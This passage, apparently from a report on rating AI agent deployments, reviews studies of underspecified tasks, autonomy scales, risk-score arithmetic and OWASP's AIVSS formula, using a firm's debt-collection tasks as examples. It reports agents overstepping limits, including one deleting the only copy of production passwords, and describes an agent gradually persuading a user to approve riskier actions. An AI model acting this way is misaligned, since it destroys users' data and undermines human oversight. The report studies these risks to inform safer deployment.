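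*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents could otherwise do, producing 285 incomplete versions. On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every original, on 47% of the incomplete versions, and on 78% of the incomplete versions when it could ask a simulated user questions. Missing information lowered success less in programming tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 79% without asking. Agents can sometimes find a missing detail in the files. They also respond to hints about whether questions are welcome. In one test, telling Sonnet that the user was very busy cut its questions from 186 to 124 over 300 runs.

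The kind of gap also matters. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One is complete, and the others leave the goal, the context or the constraints either vague or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. The table shows the complete version and the three with information missing.

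| Version | Finished the task | Kept within the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent that isn't given a goal usually gets stuck, and someone notices, but an agent that isn't given the constraints finishes as often as before, so the result looks fine. Huang and colleagues scored agents on unstated rules and supplied tools that made those rules easy to break. The 4.7% therefore shows that agents didn't reconstruct the missing rules, which is a weaker finding than that they ignore rules.

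Answering the agents' questions would have helped little with missing constraints, because agents rarely asked about limits they had no reason to suspect. The agents received no replies, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were. The estimates also bear on whether vague wording is worse than missing information. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to guess confidently, while deleting the information could prompt a question. In Huang and colleagues' results, agents without replies did worse with missing goals than with vague ones, but better once the estimate allowed for answers.

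Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, looked at which part of an instruction was vague. They wrote 32 instructions for each of 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting an old branch of code, for a total of 2,208. The instructions for each job differed only in how clearly they stated the intended action, how exactly they named the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. Five combinations of agent software and model then worked without asking permission for each action.

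When the agents acted on an instruction that named the exact target, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest targets, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%. Part of the fall was unavoidable, since several objects fitted the vague wording and only one counted as correct. But the agents could have stopped to ask, as those using Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 38% to 45% of all runs and the one using DeepSeek-v4 did in 1.7%. Vagueness about the action lowered the success rate less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Wording that signalled danger to shared systems barely changed how often agents acted, which was 64.0% of runs with such wording and 65.5% of runs without it.

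Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but the rate did not rise steadily as the intended action became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something definite to ask, such as which branch to delete. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that a useful question must be one the user can answer, and it must concern something that affects success. For example, a manager may be unable to say how many customers the firm can risk annoying if they have never thought about it.

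Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested whether telling an agent its limits helps keep it within them. They gave Claude Code 76 jobs, once with a paragraph saying what it was allowed to do and once without. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs with out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1% when Claude Code ran on GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. While tidying a folder in one job, Sonnet deleted everything in it, including the only copy of some production passwords.

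The effect was much smaller in a broader set of 500 jobs that also varied the prompt style, files and other features, with clearer limits making a difference of only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6. The software running the model could matter more. Across those jobs, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. An openness score therefore can't predict how often a particular agent will overstep.

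### Counting the acceptable plans

A rater can score openness by counting the materially different plans a competent person would accept as obeying the request. Two plans differ materially if they use different methods or place different burdens on the people affected. For example, hiring a debt collector is a different plan from sending a polite letter, but rewording the letter doesn't create a new plan. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a similar standard to judge agents after the fact. Its grading instructions are based on the changes and side effects a reasonable user would expect, and they allow more latitude for "fix the build" than for a precise request.

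The word "competent" excludes plans that fit the wording of the instructions but no sensible employee would consider, such as threatening customers. The experiments give little reason to assume that an agent will also rule them out, so the firm should write down the limits its staff take for granted.

Pu and colleagues offer a way to check the count: they ran agents several times on each incomplete task and compared the final states. If a rater counts one plan but trial runs on a copy of the firm's data end in three different ways, the request was probably more open than the rater thought. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because agents can all make the same wrong guess. The method also identifies instructions that are shorter but no more open. "Find me all users" omits the age range in "find me all users between 18 and 34", but it is still a clear request, just for a different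 set of users.

On the illustrative scale, a task scores 0 if it has one acceptable plan and leaves nothing of consequence to decide. It scores 1 if it has one plan but leaves details such as wording or order open. If it has several materially different plans, it scores 2 if the request specifies which side effects are acceptable and 3 if it doesn't. The autonomy score covers whether a person approves the chosen plan.

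| Task | What the request leaves open | Materially different plans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: draft a reminder | Wording and tone | One | 1 |
| B: send to a fixed list | Nothing, if the firm supplies the text | One | 0 |
| C: choose customers and send | Wording, and whom to contact first | One | 1 |
| D: cut overdue invoices by 30% | Methods, terms and acceptable side effects | At least 15 | 3 |
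| E: delete old records | Nothing, if the rule is exact | One | 0 |

Task B scores lower than Task A, assuming the system fills names and amounts into the firm's standard reminder. If the system wrote each message itself, Task B would also score 1.

Task C is harder to score. The system might start with the largest debts or the oldest, but overdue customers get a polite email either way, so these count as one plan. If the system could decide never to chase certain customers, it would place a burden on some and not others, so the score should be at least 2.

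Task E's score of 0 depends on how the rule is worded. "Older than seven years" could mean seven years since the firm created the record or seven years since the customer's last order. Under the first reading, some current customers' records would be deleted, so the rule has to specify which date counts.

In Task D, the system can use any combination of four methods: email, telephone, payment plans and referral to collectors. That gives 15 combinations, without counting the possible terms of a payment plan or the option of treating some customers differently. The firm could lower the score to 2 by ruling out collectors, capping payment plans at three months, limiting calls to one a week and stating how many complaints it will tolerate. The system would still have several ways to reach the target, but it would no longer have to guess what the firm was willing to sacrifice to get there.

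## Scoring how much a person stays involved

The firm can control how the system reaches its target in Task D by writing limits into the instructions, or by having a manager check the work as it proceeds. The less checking there is, the higher the autonomy score. Engineers have graded machines in a similar way for almost fifty years, usually on a single scale where each level gives the machine more independence than the one below.

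### Ladders for submersibles, cars and robots

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in 1978, while studying remotely operated undersea robots. They thought fully autonomous robots were not yet feasible, and recommended adding modest computer help while a person kept making at least the higher-level decisions. At level 1, the person decides everything. Over the next three levels, the computer goes from offering options to recommending one. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 to level 9 it acts alone. It always reports afterwards at level 7, but only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides the person should know at level 9. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

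SAE International's driving levels have a clearer dividing line. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the driver does some or all of the driving at levels 0 to 2, while the system, when engaged, does all of it at levels 3 to 5. At level 3 the driver must still be ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver under certain conditions, and a level 5 car never needs one.

Both ladders mainly grade how a person and a machine share the work, which is a poor measure of how hard the work is. A washing machine needs nobody during a wash, but few people would call it highly autonomous. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, use this example to explain why a working group sponsored by NIST scored unmanned vehicles and other robots on three axes. These are human independence, which is what people usually mean by an autonomy level,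 the complexity of the mission, and the complexity of the environment. Each axis score is a weighted average of finer measures, such as the share of the mission that the robot plans for itself. The group considered averaging the three axes into a single index but thought the result would probably be too simple. It later renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

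The group defined autonomy as a machine's own ability to sense, plan and act, and expected risk to fall as that ability came closer to what the mission required. By this reasoning, a search robot that can cross rubble without help is safer to send into a collapsed building than one that can't. Designers of scales for AI agents mostly have the opposite worry, that a capable machine will act without anyone checking it.

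### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They describe five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. To compare the levels, they imagine giving the same request to an agent with the same model and tools at each level. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

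| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises pages and completes code on demand | Direct all the work |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| L3 | Consultant | Does most of the work and asks for advice on direction | Comment, pause the work and request changes |
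| L4 | Approver | Does the work and asks only for passwords or for approval of certain steps | Answer when asked |
| L5 | Observer | Produces the whole report and finds its own way around obstacles | Read the logs or switch the agent off |

An L2 user can take over a task that is going badly, such as when the agent starts citing papers that don't exist. At L3 there may be no way to take over, so the user has to ask for changes. L3 and L4 agents also ask the user different kinds of questions. Before writing the report, an L3 agent might ask what the user needs from it, while an L4 agent might choose a casual, bullet-pointed format and ask the user to approve or reject it.

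Feng, McDonald and Zhang think the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because simple errors can build up with nobody to correct them. They allow exceptions, such as an agent confined to a simulation, or work so complex that a user who stepped in would make the result worse.

A firm that adopts this scale should also check who the "user" is. The term covers whoever made the request, including another AI system. An agent that asks a second agent for approval could therefore be at L4 with no person involved.

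### Six levels for the agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the SAE driving levels. They call whoever directs the agent its "principal", which is usually one or more people but can be another AI system.

| Level | What the agent does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: none | Acts only as the principal dictates | Controls everything |
| A.1: restricted | Carries out a single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
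| A.2: partial | Carries out a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3: intermediate | Carries out most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4: high | Carries out all tasks independently in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5: full | Carries out all tasks | Has no oversight or control |

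ChatGPT-3.5 gets A.2 because a person has to start each task and check the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets A.3 because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. AlphaGo also gets A.3, although people had to start and end its games and deal with technical faults.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't regard A.5 as a goal, because it means the principal has lost control. They would make an exception only for a system whose effects are fully contained and whose capabilities are reliably aligned and significantly limited.

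### One task on both scales

In Task C, the system chooses overdue customers every day and sends them reminders without approval. This is L5 on the user-role scale, because the firm can only read the log or switch the system off. It would be L4 if the system stopped to ask for help when, say, its email password expired.

Task C could get two different scores on the other scale, depending on what counts as a "task". If a task is one of the firm's various jobs, sending reminders is a single automated task, and Task C is at A.1. If a task is a step within the job, the system does every task independently, and Task C is at A.4 or even A.5. The definition of A.1 supports the first reading, but Waymo's car gets A.4 for driving, which is only one kind of job, and that supports the second. On the first reading, Task C is at the top of one scale and near the bottom of the other, as a washing machine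 would be.

The scales disagree because Feng, McDonald and Zhang consider only what the user can still do, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider how much of the work the agent takes on. If the firm handed over all its debt collection but had a manager make the critical decisions, the system would rise from A.1 to A.3 and fall from L5 to L3 or L4.

The numbers also differ where the scales seem to describe the same arrangement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, treats the wording of A.3 as equivalent to L2. Kevin Feng worked on both the survey and the user-role scale, so the comparison carries some authority. But a reader could reasonably match A.3 to L3, since the A.3 agent does most of the work and asks for input only on critical decisions.

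The role names can also mislead raters. A clerk who approves every message in Task B sounds like an L4 approver. But an L4 user hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang say that an agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. A rater who relied on the name alone would put Task B just one level below Task C, even though the clerk controls everything that leaves the firm.

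### Capability and permission

Feng, McDonald and Zhang mainly argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Their imagined research agent has the same model, tools and environment at all five levels of autonomy. A developer can make a very capable agent stop and ask at every step, or let a weak one run alone on simple, well-defined jobs. Buying a better model is therefore no reason for the firm to drop the clerk's approval.

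The argument also applies to AI companies' safety policies, many of which set danger thresholds based on what a model can do by itself, such as earn its own revenue. Suppose an L5 agent reaches that threshold and an L4 agent doesn't because it has to wait for one simple approval. The L4 agent would count as safer under the policy, although anyone willing to click "approve" could get the same result from it.

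Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose "autonomy certificates". A developer would give an outside body, such as a government agency, nonprofit or company, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent operates at a stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests and, if satisfied, issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate with its current tools and environment. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to reapply, though minor changes might get a quicker review.

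Testing for a level is harder than defining one. In the proposed "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and then more actively in each round, until the agent succeeds. But an agent can fail alone because it isn't good enough or because its developers made it wait for permission, and its success rate could be the same in both cases. Evaluators would have to use records of what the user did to tell these cases apart. Otherwise, the certificate would measure the agent's capability rather than the user's involvement.

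Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, avoid this problem by grading the two separately. Their scheme, written for the oil company ExxonMobil, has five levels of capability, C1 to C5, and five of permission, A1 to A5. The permission labels look like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's but mean different things, so the nicknames are safer to use:

- Hands on (A1): a person calls the agent for each small task.
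- Instructions on (A2): the agent gives advice and people carry it out.
- Eyes on (A3): the agent acts under supervision.
- Mind on (A4): people set the goals and limits but don't approve individual steps.
- Mind off (A5): people set policies and the agent runs within them.

Reviewers grade capability first, and the result caps the permission, so a C4 system can have at most A4. They then consider the risk, including whether anyone could reverse the agent's actions and who would be accountable for them, and lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If a system is too risky even at A1, the company has to redesign it.

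Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use, each running one level below its cap. The first finds gaps in drilling data, works out their cause and starts jobs to repair them. It has C4 capability but only A3 permission, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It could act under supervision, but the company lets it only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. The company could cut the first system back to advice, or restore its permission later, without grading its capability again. Zheng and colleagues give no error counts for either system, so the cases show how to apply the scheme but not whether it chose the right levels.

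### Thirty products on one scale

Staufer and colleagues applied the five user roles to products available at the end of 2025, working from public documents and demonstrations. Their survey covers 12 chat products, 5 browser or device agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

Chat assistants were mostly at L1 to L3. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carried out one set of actions and then waited for the next prompt. Browser agents were at L4 to L5. Once users had given a task to Perplexity's Comet or Browser Use's agent, they had little chance to redirect it before it finished.

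Many products covered several levels. Ordinary chat was at L1, while a "deep research" mode in the same product could reach L3 to L5. ChatGPT Agent ranged from L2 to L4 and asked for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Staufer and colleagues warn that when one chat window offers both simple answers and actions on the web, users may not realise which requests have consequences outside the chat.

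On the business platforms, the level changed between setting up an agent and running it. A customer of HubSpot's Breeze works closely with the software, at L1 to L3, while designing an agent. The finished agent can start by itself when a record changes and run at L5. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but customers can let agents that start automatically run without it. Two firms with the same subscription could therefore have very different levels of human involvement.

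A product therefore has no single autonomy level, so a firm can't copy a score from a brochure. It has to look at the mode and settings it will use for each task. It also has to check for an off-switch, which an L5 user is supposed to have. Only 20 of the 30 products documented a way to pause or stop the agent, and four that could run autonomously, including Breeze, documented none. These products may have a switch that their public documents don't mention, but an agent without one would leave its user with less control than L5 allows.

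### The case against a single ladder

Chan and colleagues left autonomy off their list of characteristics because they found that it combines things they wanted to keep apart and overlaps with all four listed characteristics. In their view, the factory robots that affect only their own product are autonomous but have no agency.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept the distinction and give a similar example. An agent that can use only a calculator, but runs all day in the background without supervision, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. They keep the word "autonomy" but narrow it to the user's involvement, whereas Chan and colleagues don't use it. Both solutions work, as long as another part of the rating records what the agent can reach.

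Other ladders combine several properties in one scale. From level 7 to level 9 of the 1978 ladder, the computer always acts alone and only the reporting changes. Zheng and colleagues build reversibility into their permission levels. At A3, an agent may act without approval if someone can reverse the action or limit the damage. Including reversibility makes sense for deciding what to permit, but a firm that also scored it separately would count the missing backup in Task E twice.

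Any scale based on roles also gives credit for a person who may not be paying attention. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at L4, and they worry that an agent with aims of its own could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. The agent would still be rated L4, even though its user was no longer an effective check on it. The firm can test whether the clerk in Task B is paying attention by planting mistakes, as in Task A.

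Defenders of ladders reply that people can understand and remember them. A manager can grasp "eyes on" much faster than a table of measurements. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the driving levels, says they are meant to give engineers, lawyers, journalists and the public a common terminology. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue for a few clearly defined levels, because lawyers and risk managers have to apply them alongside engineers.

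Even the driving levels needed to be explained more clearly to consumers. SAE first issued a chart of them in 2016, and SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) describes a new version meant to do this. A short scale is still a good way to record one property, but people may wrongly use it to judge the others too. Scoring reach and reversibility separately makes that mistake much less likely.

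### Scores for the five tasks

On the illustrative scale, a task scores 0 if the system only supplies material and a person takes any action that follows. It scores 1 if the system acts, but only after a person approves each action or a complete plan. It scores 2 if a person approves only some of the actions, or can step in while the system works. It scores 3 if nobody takes part after the work starts, except to read the logs or switch the system off. Only a person's approval counts, so replacing the clerk in Task B with a second AI system would raise the score to 3.

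| Task | Human involvement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: draft a reminder | A clerk reads the draft and sends it | 0 |
| B: send to a fixed list | A clerk approves each message | 1 |
| C: choose customers and send | Nobody | 3 |
| D: cut overdue invoices by 30% | Nobody | 3 |
| E: delete old records | A person confirms the whole job before it starts | 1 |

None of the five tasks scores 2, but Tasks B and D would with small changes. Task B would score 2 if its messages went out automatically unless the clerk stopped them within an hour, which matches level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. A chance to object scores higher than a requirement to approve because the messages would go out even if the clerk was away. Neither of the two newer scales has a separate level for this arrangement. Task D would drop to 2 if a manager had to approve each referral to a debt collector while the system handled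 everything else alone.

Tasks C and D both score 3 because nobody is involved in either. D is much more likely to end in a serious dispute with a customer, but this score measures only human involvement. The scores for channels, reversibility, delay and openness reflect that difference.

Task E scores 1 for autonomy but 2 for directness, even though both scores depend on the same click. It scores 2 for directness because one confirmation for thousands of records doesn't let a person stop each deletion. The autonomy score depends on whether a person has approved what the system will do. An exact rule leaves the system nothing to choose, so a person who reads the rule and confirms it has approved the whole plan. A similar click at the start of Task D would leave its score at 3, because the manager would be approving a target without knowing how the system would reach it.

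## Combining the scores

A manager with five scores for each task may still want a single number, or a yes or no. The table lists the illustrative scores. "Irreversibility" is the reversibility score, renamed because a higher number means a mistake is harder to undo. "Openness" is the underspecification score.

| Task | Directness and channels | Irreversibility | Delay | Openness | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
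| A: draft a reminder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: send to a fixed list | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: choose customers and send | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D: cut overdue invoices by 30% | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E: delete old records | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Four simple rules for combining them give these results:

| Task | Sum of all five | Directness × irreversibility | Product of all five | Irreversibility of 3? |
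|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | No |
| C | 8 | 2 | 6 | No |
| D | 14 | 6 | 162 | No |
| E | 6 | 6 | 0 | Yes |

If the firm adds the scores, Task E, the deletion without a backup, ranks below the daily reminders of Task C. If the firm multiplies directness by irreversibility, Task E ranks above Task C and ties with Task D. If it multiplies all five scores, Task E ties with a harmless draft, even though it is the only task that a threshold on irreversibility would stop.

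### Why the rules disagree

The scores are only ranks. The firm could relabel the top level of a dimension 10 instead of 3 without changing the order of the tasks on it. Task E's sum would then rise from 6 to 13, passing Task C's, which would stay at 8. Adding the original scores means assuming that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 1 to 2, which the raters never judged.

Adding the scores also gives every dimension equal weight by default. Tasks C and E have the same score for directness. Task E is two points higher on irreversibility, while Task C is one point higher on delay, one on openness and two on autonomy, so Task C's total is two points higher. If irreversibility counted double, both tasks would total 9, and with any larger weight Task E would lead. The order therefore depends on how much the firm minds a permanent loss compared with a long wait or an absent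 supervisor.

Multiplication makes sense for some pairs of scores. If a system has no way to act, it doesn't matter how hard its actions would be to undo, so a directness of 0 should make the product 0. But the product of all five scores for Task E is 0 because its rule is exact and the firm can check the same day that the system followed it, even though neither fact would bring back a deleted record. Numbering the levels from 1 to 4 would change only the labels, not the tasks, but it would remove the zeros and give Task E a product of 24, well above the draft's 2 but still below Task C's 96.

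### The sum inside the efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix, which combines an agent's degree of impact with its kind of environment, is also a sum. Let constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact count as 1, 2 and 3, and simulated, mediated and physical environments as 0, 1 and 2. Every cell above the observation-only row then follows one formula:

efficacy level = impact + environment

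Comprehensive impact in a physical environment gives 3 + 2 = 5, the top level. The observation-only row is an exception. The sums there would be 0, 1 and 2, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set all three cells to 0.

The formula gives impact and environment equal weight, so three very different agents get level 3: one with comprehensive control of a simulation, one with intermediate impact through people, and one with constrained impact on physical objects. If environment counted double, they would get 3, 4 and 5. If impact counted double, they would get 6, 5 and 4, which reverses the order. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the levels as rules of thumb, and equal weights may do little harm in a first sorting. The weights would matter more if a regulator attached legal duties to level 3, because the same duties would then apply to a program with complete control of a video game and a robot that can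 make a few movements in a factory.

### The dispute over risk matrices

Risk managers have long argued about a similar tool, the risk matrix, a table that combines ratings of how often something might happen and how bad it would be into a priority, such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed the mathematics of these tables and found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Quantitatively very different risks can also get the same rating, which he calls range compression. The five-score sum compresses even more than a matrix with a few dozen cells. It turns 1,024 possible profiles into 16 totals, and 155 profiles share Task C's total of 8.

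A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose it counts a probability as high above 50% and a loss as high above $50,000. A hazard with a 60% chance of costing $15,000 is high on probability and low on loss, so the matrix rates it medium. A hazard with a 40% chance of costing $35,000 is low on both, so the matrix rates it low. But the expected loss is $9,000 for the medium hazard and $14,000 for the low one. Cox found that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

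Well-run AI deployments may have a similar pattern. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and a firm that follows this advice will give its systems the most autonomy where mistakes are easiest to undo. High autonomy scores will then tend to go with low irreversibility scores, and vice versa. Adding the two hides this difference, as it does for Tasks C and E, which both total 4. Cox could show that a rating was wrong by checking it against frequency multiplied by severity, but coupling has no such quantity, so the objection to the sum is that it depends on arbitrary choices.

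Weighting the scores doesn't remove the arbitrariness. The Eight to Late blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out that the weights can themselves be highly subjective. It also cites author Douglas Hubbard's warning that many standards endorse weighted scores and risk matrices despite their flaws.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing ranks with real quantities and probability distributions. For Task E, the firm might estimate a 2% chance that the deletion rule is wrong and a loss of $200,000 if it is. The expected loss is $4,000, so a $500 backup that prevents nearly all of it is worth buying. The firm couldn't work that out from a score of 3. The 2% may be little more than a guess, but the firm can test a range. The expected loss is $400 at 0.2% and $10,000 at 5%, so the backup is worth buying unless the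 chance of a mistake is very small. Openness is harder to quantify this way because it has no natural unit like dollars or days.

Talbot (2018) defends the matrix, arguing that it promotes discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating, and keeps people on track in a risk workshop. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings from it. In another reply to the critics, he agrees with most of their findings but objects that they study matrices apart from the way people use them, much as a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose doesn't reflect how patients take it. This is a fair defence of a matrix that people argue over in a meeting, but a weaker one of a combined score that software uses to approve or block an agent's actions, because then nobody discusses the result.

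### OWASP's formula

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, has a formula for AI agents called the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Spektion, a security company, still listed 0.8 as the current version in mid-2026.

AIVSS rates a security flaw in an agent. It starts with the flaw's score under version 4.0 of CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws. An assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

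- **Control and tools:** acting without human approval, the breadth and privilege of its tools, and how far natural language directs its actions.
- **Behaviour:** use of context, unpredictability, and opacity, which is how hard it is to trace a decision.
- **Change and connection:** memory across sessions, switching between identities, working with other agents, and modifying itself.

The factors raise the score by filling part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

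uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total / 10) × threat

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation

The threat value is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation value is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The formula uses 0.97 for threat and 1 for mitigation unless the assessor has a reason to change them.

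In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw scores only 2.1 on CVSS, but the agent's ten factors total 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 4.98. Adding that to the CVSS score gives a final score of 7.1, which counts as high. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because most of the score comes from those rather than from the flaw itself.

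The formula's main advantage is that anyone can follow it. Two assessors with different results can compare their inputs to find where they disagree, and a more severe flaw never gets a lower score if the other inputs stay the same. OWASP tells users not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 alike because both are critical. But the formula itself adds ten factor ratings with equal weight, even though those ratings are ranks just as the final score is. OWASP also says the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 is meaningful because it crosses from medium to high, while a larger gap within one band, such as 7.2 to 8.8, is not supposed to affect priorities.

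In OWASP's ten worked examples, AIVSS scores span a narrower range than CVSS scores. The CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands, from low to critical. The AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated critical and three rated high. This is partly because the examples describe successful attacks on agents with no effective safeguards.

Strong safeguards multiply the score by 0.67, which can take it well below the CVSS score that OWASP describes as a floor. No flaw can then score above 6.7, so none can count as high or critical. In another example, an attacker uses an agent to infect a company's internal systems through a flaw that scores 9.4. With strong safeguards, the AIVSS score would be 6.6, or medium. That may be right if the safeguards work, but no data yet supports the size of the reduction. OWASP calls 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations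 report how well their safeguards perform.

The firm couldn't use AIVSS to rank its five tasks. The formula starts from a security flaw, and a badly worded deletion rule isn't one. The ten factors also omit reversibility and evaluation delay.

### Counting one fact twice

Adding scores is also a problem when two of them record the same fact. Chan and colleagues write that autonomy "corresponds most closely to directness of impact", so a rating that adds scores for both may count one missing approval twice.

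If the firm stops requiring the clerk to approve each message in Task B, directness rises from 1 to 2 and autonomy from 1 to 3. These three extra points double the total to 6, the same as Task E's. The lack of a backup adds only two points to Task E, because a tested backup would lower its irreversibility from 3 to 1. By this sum, removing approval for a batch of standard reminders increases coupling more than making the loss of the firm's records permanent.

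Leaving out autonomy would avoid the double count but lose information. Tasks C and E, which have the same directness score, would tie at 5, even though a person approves the whole plan in Task E and nothing in Task C.

Another solution is to score channels only by how far they reach and to record approval only under autonomy. Task B would then get 2 for its email channel, like Task C, and removing the clerk would change one score instead of two. But the channel score would no longer measure directness as Chan and colleagues use the term, because their definition depends on whether a person intervenes.

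Published schemes have similar overlaps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define a mediated environment as one in which people turn an agent's output into action, so human involvement affects both their efficacy and autonomy scores. IMDA lists autonomy, task complexity and system complexity as risk factors, but says the third can result from a combination of the first two. OWASP's example of an agent with missing logs counts the missing logs twice, once as the flaw that CVSS scores and again as a full point for opacity. Without that point, the AIVSS score would fall from 8.3 to 7.8.

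Overlap is less of a problem when the scores aren't added together. Readers of IMDA's list can see that two entries describe the same thing, which they couldn't see from a total.

### Rules that forbid combinations

A threshold rule attaches a consequence to a score or a combination of scores, so it needs no arithmetic. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) proposes a rule based on one property, that developers should avoid agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits. All five tasks would pass, including Task D, because none lets the system write code. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes limits on agency that differ by field, with overall ceilings to prevent harm to society as a whole. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to full autonomy but make an exception for contained, aligned and limited systems, so their rule depends on a combination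 of scores.

The tiers at Dayos, the software company in IMDA's case study, also work as thresholds. The agent may not work on any request in the top tier, even if automating it would be convenient, and every two weeks a reviewer audits a sample of the requests the agent handles alone. OWASP's team is working on decision trees to use alongside its formula, in which the answers to a series of questions lead to an action.

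The firm could adopt three rules of its own:

1. If irreversibility is 3, the system may not start until the firm can restore whatever it changes.
2. If autonomy is 3 and irreversibility is at least 2, a person must approve the actions that are hardest to undo.
3. If autonomy is 3 and openness is at least 1, a manager must read a sample of the system's work every week.

Tasks A and B could go ahead. Tasks C and D would need the weekly sample, and Task D would also need a manager's approval for payment plans and referrals to debt collectors. Task E would have to wait for a tested backup. The rules use only the order of the scores, so if the firm changed the top level from 3 to 10 in both the scores and the rules, these results would stay the same.

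Thresholds make disputes over single scores more important. A rater who agreed with Tomašev and colleagues that a sent email is irreversible would give Tasks B and C a 3, and the first rule would stop both. Anyone who wants a task approved also has a reason to argue for a 2. The rules also don't rank permitted tasks, so a manager can't use them to decide which to look at first. A sum gives at least a rough ranking.

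### Profiles that stay separate

The remaining option is to keep the scores separate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do this with their four dimensions, although one of them, efficacy, is already a sum. 凤凰网 contrasts their profiles with the EU's AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which start from an overall level of risk for each system. IMDA also lists its impact and likelihood factors separately and gives no formula for combining them.

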